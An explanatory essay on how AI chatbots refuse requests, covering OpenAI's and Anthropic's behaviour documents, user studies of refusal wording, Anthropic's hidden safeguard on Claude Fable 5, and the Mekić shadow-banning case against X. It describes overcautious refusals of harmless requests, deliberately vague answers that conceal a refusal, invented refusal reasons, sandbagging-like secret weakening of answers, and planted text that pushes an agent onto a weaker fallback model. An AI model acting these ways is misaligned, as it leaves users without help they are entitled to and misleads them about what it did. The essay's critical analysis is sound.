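OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, both publish long documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since revised, says the company publishes it to show how it shapes its models and to let the public discuss improvements. People can therefore look up the general standards behind a refusal, much as a lung patient can look up the weights, but nobody can calculate a chatbot's answer from those standards.

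The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company organises the guidance around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of. A model that holds back half an answer and presents the rest as complete isn't truthful about what it does, so the value seems to require a model to admit that it is declining. It is harder to derive a duty to give reasons, because "I won't help with that" is truthful even though it explains nothing.

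The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that Claude should be open about declining, and it treats giving a watered-down answer while pretending otherwise as a form of dishonesty. Claude doesn't always have to give its reasons. But even when a business that uses Claude has restricted what it may discuss, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look for help elsewhere.

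US credit law is stricter about reasons, since a lender can't refuse an applicant and withhold its reasons. Both AI companies give priority to telling users that the model has refused, rather than why. That is enough for a user who only needs to know to ask somebody else, but it doesn't help her find out whether the model misunderstood her.

These documents describe aims, and the models don't always meet them. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German news site, quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new version with the old one and found them similar in practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases.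 Deciding whether to refuse is often difficult because the same question can come from a worried parent or a stalker.

### "I can't" and "I shouldn't"

A model may decline a request because it can't help, for example when somebody asks for today's gold price and it has no access to live data, or because its developer doesn't want it to help. Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) studied both situations in *"As an AI language model, I cannot"*, an early experiment on the subject. They compared a bare denial with three longer ones: a factual explanation, an opinion about the request, and a suggestion of something else to do. Their main result, as summarised in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), was that people found the bare denials more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than the more informative styles.

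Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied people's reactions outside the laboratory. On the website Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, gets answers from two models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Pasch analysed 49,938 of these contests, excluding longer conversations. He labelled 3,500 responses by hand and used them to train a program that sorted the rest, with 88% accuracy on a test set. The program distinguished ethical grounds, such as safety or law, from technical ones, such as missing data, and refusals from disclaimers, in which the model mentions a problem but still attempts the task.

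| Type of response | Share of responses | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |

Ethical refusals won 4% of the time against an ordinary answer, and technical refusals won 13%. The gap remained when Pasch controlled for which models were competing, the length of the responses and how closely they matched the request.

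The low figures for refusals in general are unsurprising, because the voters had written the requests themselves and most of them presumably preferred the model that did what they asked. Their votes don't measure whether the other model was right to decline, or whether it explained its refusal well.

Both kinds of refusal leave the person without an answer, but Pasch suggests that people accept a technical refusal as a limit of the system and take an ethical one as a judgement about themselves. The competing answers might also explain the difference. If one model can't give a gold price because it has no live data, a rival that gives one may well have made it up, and the voter may suspect this. If one model refuses to write a rude joke, the rival's joke may be exactly what the voter wanted. Pasch's analysis doesn't measure how good the rival's answer was, so it can't separate these explanations.

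Among ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a win rate 9 points higher, and the same increase in how closely the wording matched the request was associated with a win rate 1.6 points higher. Longer refusals can contain reasons, alternatives or just more apologies, so this is only indirect evidence that giving reasons helps. For technical refusals, length made no clear difference.

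The subject of the request mattered too, though less than one might expect. OpenAI's moderation software, which Pasch used to identify sensitive requests, did not flag 70% of the requests that models had refused on ethical grounds. The unflagged requests included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 7% of contests when the software had not flagged the request and 11% when it had. The rate was 17% for hateful requests, but there were only 41 of those, so this is about seven votes.

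Pasch's categories describe how models word their refusals, and the wording can be misleading. In one of his examples, a user asks how to hack a computer and the model replies, "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request." Pasch classes this as an ethical refusal, although it is worded as an inability to help. In English, "I can't" can mean either "I don't know how" or "I'm not allowed to", and users often have to guess which applies.

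Pasch's results also give developers a reason to keep the reason for a refusal unclear. A technical refusal wins twice as often as an ethical one, so a company that trained its models to collect votes could gain by presenting its own policy as a technical limit. Users would then get a false explanation and might wait for a more capable model when the company doesn't intend to let any model help them.

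### The answer that doesn't say no

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested partial compliance, which they define as an answer that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete". Such an answer stays on the subject, offers only general information, and never says "I can't" or mentions that anything is missing.

The experiment had 480 participants in the United States. Each used four chatbots, one for each type of concern: dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. Each chatbot received two questions, and the participant read a motive for each question. For example, the question "What's the best way to recover deleted messages from a phone?" came either from someone helping a relative recover lost family photos and messages or from someone who wanted to expose another person's private conversations.

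The chatbot answered one of the two questions fully and declined the other in one of four ways. For some participants it declined the questions with a harmful motive, and for others it declined the harmless ones. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had written all the responses in advance. Participants rated each on scales from 1 to 7, which produced 3,840 sets of ratings. The averages below follow from the published estimates:

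| Response | Satisfaction | Frustration | Ethically appropriate | Seems transparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 2.3 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Vague answer | 4.1 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Refusal with an alternative | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Bare refusal | 2.1 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 2.7 |

Giving a reason made a refusal seem much more transparent and somewhat more satisfying. But participants found the vague answer far more satisfying, and about as transparent as a refusal with a reason, even though it concealed that the chatbot was holding anything back. The survey asked how transparent the response "seemed" about what to disclose, and an answer can seem transparent to a reader who doesn't know what is missing.

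This result depended on the participants' motives. Those with a harmless motive rated the vague answer about half a point more transparent than the refusal with a reason, while those with a harmful motive rated it about a fifth of a point less transparent. Perhaps people who wanted something specific and forbidden were more likely to notice that the vague answer left it out.

Participants did notice that the vague answers fell short. They rated them 1.3 points lower than full answers for compliance with the request, and rated refusals with a reason 3.4 points lower. But the survey had no question about whether participants thought the chatbot had withheld something or didn't know more.

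The choice of questions probably made the vague answers seem better. They included "How do vaccines work?" and "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?", for which a general reply may be nearly all that anyone wants. A programmer who asks why her code crashes would get much less from a paragraph about common causes of crashes. Participants also did not have to act on the answers. Someone who needs to recover her messages will notice how little the vague answer contains when she tries to follow it on her phone.

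Zheng and colleagues then examined nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that they gave vague answers less often than other kinds of refusal. Reward models, which score a model's answers during training, may be part of the reason, since those the researchers tested often ranked the vague answer last. The researchers see this as a fault because training then steers models away from what users like. But a reward model that rewards clear answers to harmless questions and open refusals of harmful ones should also give vague answers a low score.

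### Should a model ever decline by being vague?

Anthropic's constitution seems to rule out vague answers, and OpenAI's value of honesty and transparency probably does too. Zheng and colleagues make a reasonable case for vague answers as a "design philosophy". A chatbot can't tell whether the person asking about deleted messages owns the phone. Refusing treats an innocent person as a suspect, while answering fully may help a snoop. A general answer gives the innocent person some help and the snoop very little, without accusing either. The researchers cite studies of politeness to point out that people do the same with each other. When a neighbour asks what we earn, few of us explicitly refuse to answer.

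The security argument from access control applies here too, since a vague answer tells an attacker less than an open refusal does.

Suppose the chatbot tells the phone's owner, "Recovery depends on the device, its settings and how long ago the messages were deleted." This is true, but she may conclude that there is nothing more specific to know. If her messages were recoverable from a backup, she has lost them because the chatbot tactfully avoided saying that it was refusing. If it had said, "I can't give instructions for recovering messages, because people use them to spy on others," she would have been annoyed, but she would have known to ask the manufacturer and could have explained that the phone was hers.

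The comparison with human tact is weaker than it looks because tact depends on both sides understanding what is going on. The neighbour usually realises that we don't want to discuss our salary, but a chatbot user can't tell a deliberately vague answer from one given by a model that has no more information. Zheng and colleagues say that their approach respects the user's autonomy, but a person can hardly decide what to do next if she doesn't know that the chatbot has withheld information. Once users learn that some answers are vague on purpose, they also have reason to distrust every general answer they get.

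Much of this conflict might disappear if the chatbot gave the same general information and added, "I've left out the step-by-step instructions." Zheng and colleagues didn't test such an answer. Their closest alternative was a refusal that pointed to related material. Unlike the vague answer, it admitted the refusal, but it also said less about the question. The experiment therefore can't show whether people liked the vague answer because it gave more information or because it hid the refusal.

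The ethical disclaimers in Pasch's study admit a concern and then address the request. They won 27% of contests against ordinary answers, while ethical refusals won 4%. People apparently mind hearing about a limit much less than getting no help. The comparison is imperfect because some disclaimers preceded a complete answer. In one example, the model says that it doesn't encourage gambling and then provides the betting formulas. Still, the comparison suggests that a developer could keep much of the benefit of partial help without hiding anything, and the burden of proof should be on those who want to hide the limit.

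### Explanations work for occasional refusals

People meet repeated refusals in ordinary use, but most experiments show them one at a time. Nahar and colleagues studied what happens when a chatbot declines repeatedly, and whether people would rather have no answer than a wrong one. Their 599 participants in the United States each read replies to 18 general questions about subjects such as health, law and finance. The chatbot never declined for one group, declined twice for two groups and four times for another two. Half of the other replies were correct and half were false.

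All the refusals began with a statement such as "I'm unable to answer that question." In one group at each frequency, the chatbot added that it couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. These refusals were for lack of knowledge, so the results may not apply to refusals on ethical grounds.

On a scale from 1 to 5, average satisfaction with the refusals was:

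| | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two refusals in 18 replies | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals in 18 replies | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The increase was clear when refusals were rare, but with four refusals it was too small to distinguish from chance. Nahar and colleagues conclude that explanations can't make up for a chatbot that keeps failing to answer.

Repeated wording may be part of the cause. The experiment used only two reasons, so participants who received two refusals saw each reason once, while those who received four saw each twice. A stock phrase may become less effective with repetition, in which case a reason specific to each question would stay effective for longer. The experiment can't separate the effect of more refusals from the effect of repeated wording.

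Even the better result in the table is low. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with any kind of refusal, although they rated the false answers 0.8 points out of 5 lower for accuracy than the correct ones. Nahar and colleagues imagine a user who asks for the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850. The user may suspect that "State College" is wrong and still prefer it to "I'm not confident enough to answer". A model trained on such preferences learns to guess instead of refusing.

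Participants didn't rate a chatbot's answers as more accurate when it sometimes admitted ignorance and declined to answer than when it never declined. The refusals didn't lower their overall opinion of the chatbot either. That opinion, which covered qualities such as competence and trustworthiness, was about the same in all five groups.

The exception was people who strongly dislike uncertainty, measured by their agreement with statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain." They preferred the chatbot that always answered. They were also worse at telling its true answers from its false ones, so a developer who gave them the chatbot they preferred would expose them to the most risk.

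A satisfaction score is therefore poor evidence that a refusal was right or well explained. Nahar and colleagues accept that a system may need to decline medical or legal questions more often than its users would like.

### When a refusal passes judgement

In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied whether it is worse for a chatbot to lecture people than to tell them that it can't help. They had GPT-4o refuse harmless requests from 22 creative writers. They hoped that refusals might make writers think about when to rely on AI and when to use other resources, such as their own experience or a friend's opinion.

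Each writer brought three requests from work in progress: one for planning a text, one for writing it and one for revising it. GPT-4o first did as they asked. The researchers then instructed it to refuse the same requests. Each writer received at least 18 refusals, which varied in tone and in whether the chatbot first asked about the writer's motive. In every refusal, the chatbot said that it could not help because, as an AI, it lacked the human experience needed, and that it should not help because relying on AI diminishes the creative process. It also suggested three activities to try instead, such as visiting a café for inspiration.

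The writers disagreed about the moral part. One found it "scolding" and out of place in "just a tool", while another found it "caring". Those who wanted a tool tended to prefer the factual reason, which one of them called "objective". Those who wanted a collaborator liked warmth and encouragement but disliked personal attacks, such as an accusation of "narrative laziness". A few found even the attacks motivating.

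Most of the writers wanted both a reason and an alternative, but the reason had to fit their own view of writing. A sentence about the value of doing one's own work can seem like good advice to one person and an insult to another. One writer, who was working on a story about a real religion, accepted a refusal to review it because the AI might have misled them about what readers would like. Another said that a refusal would only spoil the enjoyment if they already knew what they wanted to write.

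This was a small study of people aged 20 to 33 who were paid and knew they would be reading refusals. A user with a deadline would probably open another chatbot. But the study does show that "should not" can mean quite different things. "It is inappropriate to ask for this" is a moral criticism of the user, while "My developer doesn't allow me to help with this" reports the developer's rule.

The second version fits better with how OpenAI describes its models. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it doesn't want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. It wants them to follow a "chain of command", which includes the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Otherwise, it says, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". If a model declines because of a company rule, a moral lecture about the request misleads users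 about where the refusal came from. It also makes it harder to hold the company responsible, much as the Houston school district could deflect responsibility by pointing to its software's scores.

Naming the rule-maker also makes a refusal easier to challenge. A writer can hardly argue with a chatbot's opinion of her creative process, but she can criticise a company's published policy, and so can journalists and regulators. A refusal that names the rule-maker may be less insulting too, since the chatbot doesn't claim to know why she asked. None of these experiments compared the two wordings directly.

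### Is the stated reason the real one?

In the laboratory experiments, the stated reasons weren't the real causes of the refusals. In Nahar and colleagues' study, the researchers decided in advance which questions the chatbot would decline and rotated the two reasons among them. The chatbot hadn't searched for anything or found conflicting information. Participants were equally satisfied with either reason. In Zheng and colleagues' study, GPT-4o wrote the explained refusals because it was instructed to refuse and give a reason.

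GPT-4o refused the creative writers' requests because the researchers had told it to. It told the writers that it lacked what it takes to help them, shortly after they had watched it carry out the same requests. One could defend this explanation by saying that GPT-4o couldn't do so "like a human would", which is how the researchers had worded the instruction, but that was not why it refused. Some writers still praised the factual explanation as objective or humble.

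Inventing reasons is a sensible way to control an experiment, and Nahar and colleagues warn readers not to treat theirs as descriptions of how a model works internally. But the benefits they and Zheng's team measured therefore came from unfaithful explanations. People can't tell a true reason from a plausible one by reading it, so a company that tests its refusals only by asking users how they feel can't find out whether its models give true reasons.

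In the studies of real refusals, Pasch sorted them by the grounds that models stated, and Zheng and colleagues sorted nine models' responses by style. Neither study checked whether the stated grounds caused the refusals. Arunkumar V could compare a model's explanation with a calculated list of every reason for a refusal, but no such list exists for an ordinary chatbot refusal.

An outsider can still test a reason by changing the fact it refers to, much as Zheng and colleagues did when they gave the nine models the same question without a motive, with a harmless one and with a harmful one. When the question itself looked innocent, the models often answered it with the harmless motive but declined in various ways with the harmful one. The user's apparent purpose was therefore part of the cause of the refusals, at least in many cases.

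They also tried 440 questions that looked harmful but had an innocent context. The models refused these more often than innocent-looking questions, even when the context was included, though including it changed the style of the refusals. Alarming words may therefore make a refusal more likely even when the context is innocent. If a refusal cites concern about a crime novelist's intentions, the actual cause may be the word "poison" in her question.

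Suppose a chatbot declines to explain how to recover deleted messages and says this could violate somebody's privacy. The user can ask again and add that the phone is hers. If the chatbot now helps, privacy was probably a real reason. If it still declines but explains how to recover deleted photos from the same phone, which can be just as private, something else about the request probably triggered the refusal. Models can give different answers to identical requests, so a fair test would repeat each version many times, which researchers can do but a user with one urgent question is unlikely to.

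Such a test assumes the model itself made the decision. If a separate safety classifier blocked the request, any reason the model offered afterwards would be a guess. A business may also have told the model to avoid a subject and keep that instruction confidential. In that case, "I can't discuss this here, and I can't tell you why" is unsatisfying but true. An invented technical excuse would probably please more people, but it would mislead them about what to do next.

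## Restrictions applied without notice: Claude Fable 5 and an account on X

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with a safeguard that would weaken some of its answers without telling the people who asked. Unlike users who get a false reason for a refusal, these people would not know that the model had limited its help. The company gave up the secrecy within two days, after a public outcry in which both sides had to explain their reasons.

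### Page 13 of the system card

Anthropic built Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on the same underlying model. It offered Mythos 5 only to vetted partners and released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with extra safety classifiers. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that these classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and "distillation", which means extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one. If a classifier detected such a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead, and Anthropic promised to tell users every time. It expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions.

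A fourth safeguard appeared only in the system card, a 319-page report on the model's abilities and risks. It applied to requests about "frontier LLM development", meaning building the most advanced language models. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective, and the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". The possible methods included changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity as it answered, and adjusting a small part of the model by further training.

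Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. A large share of those organisations' requests could still have been affected. If they sent 0.1% of all traffic and nearly all the affected requests were theirs, about 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers. If they were heavy users who sent 3% of all traffic, about 1% of their requests would have.

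The system card gave two reasons for the restriction. Anthropic was worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but that mainly restrains those who intend to comply. These reasons support limiting Fable 5's help, but they don't explain why Anthropic should hide the limit when it openly announced its blocks on hacking and dangerous biology.

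### Two different complaints

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the backlash began within hours. Some critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while holding everyone else back, which would increase its power over them. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, thought the policy would help people who say AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

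Others could accept a restriction but not the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic was entitled to use its visible filters, although they were frustrating, and asked why it had not built one for AI research too. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz called Anthropic's reasons for the restriction "fully legitimate" but said that hiding it was a serious mistake.

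*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* makes the most detailed case against the secrecy. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had often blocked harmless requests, and users' complaints had helped the company improve them. Users couldn't complain about blocks they didn't notice, and outsiders couldn't have told whether the safeguard was gradually spreading to other subjects. AI safety researchers also train models and study their internal workings, and the post describes some who were reluctant to use Fable 5 at all because they couldn't tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard.

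Safety researchers had long worried about "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms while appearing to do its best. In this case, Anthropic had arranged for something very similar. Its rule against secretly giving weakened answers governs Claude's conduct, but here the company itself weakened the answers.

### The reason for the secrecy

Late on 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic announced that it would replace the hidden safeguard with a visible one, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Requests about frontier AI development would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, like those about cybersecurity and biology. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

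Anthropic also explained the trade-off in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden one can target requests more narrowly, which allowed Anthropic to release the model quickly "with very few false positives". The reasoning seems to be that users have no reason to reword a request if they don't know about the filter, but if they see a block, they will reword the request until it gets through, so a visible filter must also catch many similar but harmless requests.

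This is a real advantage, but the harm from each mistake matters too. Suppose a hidden filter wrongly catches one harmless request in 10,000 and a visible filter catches ten. Each of the ten users gets a labelled answer from a slightly weaker model and can try again or go elsewhere. The one user caught by the hidden filter may spend a week building on bad advice. The hidden filter is better only if its mistake does less than ten times as much harm as a visible one. The users affected are best placed to judge that harm, but they can't report it if they don't know they were filtered.

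Anthropic's staff could have found some such mistakes by reviewing samples, because the company keeps all traffic on Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to find false positives. But customers would have had to take the claim of "very few" on trust.

The visible version did bring more mistakes, as Anthropic had warned. One commenter on the post about silent safeguards was moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The commenter said the work was of high quality and that they would not have known about the switch without the notice. This supports Anthropic in one respect, since a fallback may make little difference to the user. It also shows how hard it can be for people to tell from an answer alone whether they got the model they asked for.

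Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) records the change in a changelog dated 11 June. It no longer contains the original description, apart from a passage on the model's welfare which mentions that the first version modified Claude's capabilities while it was running. Readers must rely on quotations by Anthropic's critics for what the company first announced.

### What a blocked developer receives

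Developers who build products on Claude send requests through a programming interface. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* sets out what they get when a classifier blocks one. The reply arrives as a normal response, with a marker that gives "refusal" as the reason why the output stopped. It usually also contains a category and a short explanation, such as "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." There are five categories:

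| Category | What the request could do | Does Anthropic charge for a block before any output? |
|---|---|---|
| "cyber" | Enable cyber harm, such as malware | No |
| "bio" | Enable biological harm | Yes |
| "frontier_llm" | Help to develop competing AI models | Yes |
| "reasoning_extraction" | Make the model reproduce its internal reasoning | Yes |
| "general_harms" | Break another part of the usage policy | No |

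Some refusals fit none of these categories, so their category and explanation are both empty. Anthropic describes this as normal and permanent. Developers who receive such a refusal learn only that a classifier declined the request.

By default, the interface doesn't pass a blocked request to another model. If a developer turns on a fallback, the response includes the name of the model that answered and a marker where it took over. If the fallback model is too busy, the refusal can include the name of a model to try directly. Later requests in the same conversation may go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Responses to those requests still include the model's name but have no handover marker.

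People who use Claude's own apps see a notice, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that users can turn off automatic switching, so that a blocked request pauses the conversation and they choose what to do next. They can also report a block that seems wrong.

Anthropic has made the restriction visible to its direct customers, but they can still hide it from their own customers. If a law firm's research assistant runs on Fable 5, the assistant's developer receives the refusal and the name of the fallback model. Unless the developer passes these on, a lawyer who gets an answer from Opus may reasonably assume that it came from Fable.

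### What the message leaves out

A developer who sees the category "bio" knows that the block was not a technical fault, which policy to read and what kind of alternative to look for. But the example explanation above only restates the category as a sentence. It leaves out which part of the request triggered the classifier, the classifier's score, and the score at which Anthropic blocks a request. It would probably be too vague by the standards of US credit law, since it resembles telling Rosa that her credit history counted against her without saying whether the problem was its length or a missed payment.

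This matters most when the user didn't write the offending text. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web pages and its memory of earlier conversations. Suppose a hospital administrator asks Fable to summarise ten files, and one is an old security report that contains attack code. The message "cyber" will puzzle her, because she only asked for a summary. She can find the file by testing half of them, then half of the remaining suspects, and so on, which takes at most four tests. The search would be quicker if the message showed whether the problem was in her request or in a file.

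For three of the categories, Anthropic charges for each blocked test. It says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards, and the fee falls mainly on people who make many attempts. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one), someone who tried 100,000 versions of a 2,000-token request would pay $2,000. If the administrator's ten files came to 100,000 tokens and the category were "bio", her tests would cost only about a dollar, but she would be paying to find out about a block that may have been a mistake.

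Anthropic justifies the charge by saying that it measures few false positives in these categories. The false positive rate can be low even if many of the people blocked are harmless, because it depends on which blocks count as mistakes. Anthropic deliberately blocks a large fraction of the biology requests it considers "dual-use", including many about drug design, and advises professional biologists not to rely on Fable for now. Blocking a drug designer with good intentions may therefore count as correct, because Anthropic meant to stop requests like hers.

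Anthropic has been fairly open about which way its value judgement leans. It wrote at launch that it had tuned the safeguards cautiously and had prioritised a quick and safe release over precision. Understanding AI found that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback on the second day, but not a day later. Anthropic hasn't said how many harmless requests it is prepared to block to stop one dangerous request.

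There is good reason to leave out some details because, as with access policies, a precise reply helps an attacker plan the next attempt. This justifies withholding the exact threshold and the words that triggered a block. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the policy area, the purpose of the rule or the rough balance between the two kinds of mistake, because these details would tell an attacker little about how to word the next request.

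A visible fallback has its own security problem. *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026) points out that an attacker can plant text about hacking where an AI agent will read it. The text triggers the classifier, and the system hands the task to a weaker model that may be easier to manipulate. According to hadad, the best refusals are simple ones, in which the system stops and tells the user. App users can get something close to this by choosing to pause instead of switching models, but they have to find the option in the settings.

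### The account that was hard to find

Social networks have restricted users without notice for much longer than AI companies have. In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch entrepreneur and PhD student with a paid account on X (formerly Twitter), posted criticism of an EU proposal to scan private messages for images of child sexual abuse. Two days later, other users told him they could no longer find his account. X had stopped suggesting it to people who typed his name, removed his posts from search results and hidden them from the timelines of anyone who didn't already follow him.

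Mekić wrote to X and got a standard reply. In January 2024, after he had gone to court, X's lawyers told him that his post had led to a temporary restriction, and that X had lifted the restriction after finding that the post broke no rule. X's software looks for material connected with the sexual exploitation of children, and it had flagged his post, which commented on a law against such exploitation.

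Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires "hosting services", which store information for their users, to give a clear and specific statement of reasons when they restrict a user's content because it is illegal or against their terms. Such restrictions expressly include making content less visible. On 5 July 2024, Amsterdam District Court (2024) found that X's messages did not meet this requirement. The first did not disclose the restriction. The lawyers' letter did, but left out the extent of the restriction and how to challenge it. X also claimed to have sent an email in November, but could not prove that it had arrived, and the court considered it too general anyway.

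X argued that its platform was too large for it to be expected to write such messages. The court replied that the Act requires more of large platforms. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, adds that a company must give its reasons without being asked, and that the Act has only narrow exceptions, for misleading commercial content and law enforcement.

Mekić won less than the publicity suggested. The court found that X had broken Article 17 but refused to formally declare the breach, because by then he knew the reason for the restriction and had not claimed that the breach harmed him. It declared a breach of contract and awarded him $1.87, the price of about six days of his subscription. It also ordered X to give him a proper point of contact, with a penalty of €100 for each day of delay. X had complained that this small-claims procedure allowed no appeal.

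Mekić brought a second case under the GDPR to see the data X held about him. The district court ordered X to hand over notes from its internal moderation system, and X did so with large parts blacked out. On appeal, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled mostly against X. *Vragen van de leden Kathmann (GroenLinks-PvdA) en Dassen (Volt)* (Kathmann and Dassen, 2026) gives the date of the ruling as 14 April 2026. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), the judges read the full notes themselves and considered the redactions section by section. X's general fear that people would use the information to evade its systems was not enough to justify the redactions. X could withhold the exact times of automated actions, since these might show bot operators how fast the system reacts, but it had to give the day.

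The same test would suit a blocked AI request. A company would have to explain what harm each withheld detail could do, and disclose a less precise version where that is safe.

### Does a similar duty cover AI models?

Article 17 sets a useful standard of comparison for Anthropic's current messages:

| What Article 17 requires | What a blocked Fable user gets |
|---|---|
| The type, extent and duration of the restriction | A notice and the name of the model that answered |
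| The facts behind the decision | A policy area, but not the text that triggered the block |
| Whether software was involved | Yes, in the public documentation |
| The rule, and why the content breaks it | The policy area and a sentence that may only repeat it |
| Ways to challenge the decision | A feedback button, with no promise of a decision |

Article 17 probably doesn't apply to these blocks, however. It protects information that users give to a service to store, while a person who asks a chatbot a question mainly wants an answer, and storage is only incidental. One could still argue that the article applies, because a chatbot also stores conversations, a prompt is information from the user, and a block suspends part of the service, which the article also covers. The Amsterdam court had no reason to consider this argument.

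Other European rules offer partial protection. One weak answer will rarely matter enough to trigger the GDPR's limits on automated decisions, and most chatbot questions fall outside the AI Act's right to an explanation. The right of access may be more useful. If a company records that a classifier flagged someone's requests, that person could ask to see the record, as Mekić did with X's moderation notes, though they would have to suspect something first.

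Contract law might help too. The Amsterdam court refused to let X rely on terms that allowed it to withdraw any paid feature at any time, "with or without notice", because they were unfair to consumers. A European who pays for a chatbot could make a similar argument if the provider secretly gave her a weaker one. The companies and laboratories Anthropic's hidden safeguard targeted are not consumers, so they would need another basis for a claim.

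None of this creates a clear duty to tell AI users about a restriction. Anthropic disclosed the hidden safeguard in the system card and dropped it because of public criticism. A less candid company might have avoided the criticism by disclosing nothing.

### What a hidden restriction takes away

X may limit the spread of abuse material, and Anthropic may decline to help its competitors. Comparing a hidden restriction with an open one of the same scope helps show what is wrong with doing either secretly.

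Suppose Mira, who studies AI safety at a university, asks Fable for code to spread the training of a model across several machines, and a classifier mistakes her for a competitor. If Fable refuses openly, she can use another company's model, tell Anthropic about the mistake, or accept code from Opus and test it more carefully than usual. If Fable gives her deliberately weakened code without telling her, she has no reason to do any of this. She may spend days looking for a mistake in her own work, or conclude that her method doesn't work and abandon it. She would also pay Fable's price, which Lambert put at twice that of Opus, for an answer that might be no better than Opus's.

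Weakening some answers without notice also makes the other answers harder to interpret. Suppose Mira sends 1,000 requests. The safeguard weakens 10 of the answers, and another 50 are poor for ordinary reasons. With notices, she can take those 10 requests elsewhere and learn from the other 50 what Fable is bad at. Without notices, she has 60 poor answers, each with a one-in-six chance of having been weakened deliberately. If she then publishes a comparison of several models, she will also attribute the effects of Anthropic's policy to Fable's abilities.

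People decide how thoroughly to check an AI model's answers from experience. If Fable has written good code for Mira for months, she will reasonably check its next piece less thoroughly. A hidden safeguard makes that experience misleading on the subjects it covers, so it isn't enough to reply that AI models make mistakes anyway and she should check every answer. When an answer is deliberately weakened, unlike when it is simply weak, Anthropic would know that her experience is misleading and she would not.

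Anthropic did publish the policy, which counts in its favour, since a customer who read page 13 could have avoided Fable for anything close to frontier development. But Mira can't tell from a general warning which of her 60 poor answers to distrust. Most people would have read only the launch announcement, where Anthropic listed three kinds of block and promised to announce each one. If they saw no notice, they would naturally have assumed they were getting the full model.

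The best argument for secrecy concerns people who mean harm. Techdirt's *DSA Ruling* (2024) objects that Article 17 requires websites to explain their decisions to trolls, and in effect bans hiding a malicious user's posts without telling him. A spammer who is notified opens a new account instead of wasting his time on posts nobody can see. He has little claim to be told, since he would use the information only to keep spamming.

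A company can't notify only the innocent users it restricts, because if it knew who they were, it would not have restricted them. Secrecy therefore hides restrictions from both spammers and users like Mekić, and it may hide them better from users like Mekić. A professional spammer can search for his own posts from a second account every morning, while Mekić found out because other people happened to tell him. Leerssen notes that removal from search results is among the easier restrictions to prove, and that subtler ones, such as showing a post to fewer people, are much harder.

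Weakened AI answers are even harder to detect. In the discussion of the silent safeguards, one commenter expected well-funded rivals to work out the pattern within hours, while another doubted that anyone who had never seen Fable's full abilities could recognise the weakened version. If the first is right, secrecy fails against the people it targets, and if the second is right, it works but also prevents people like Mira from discovering a mistake.

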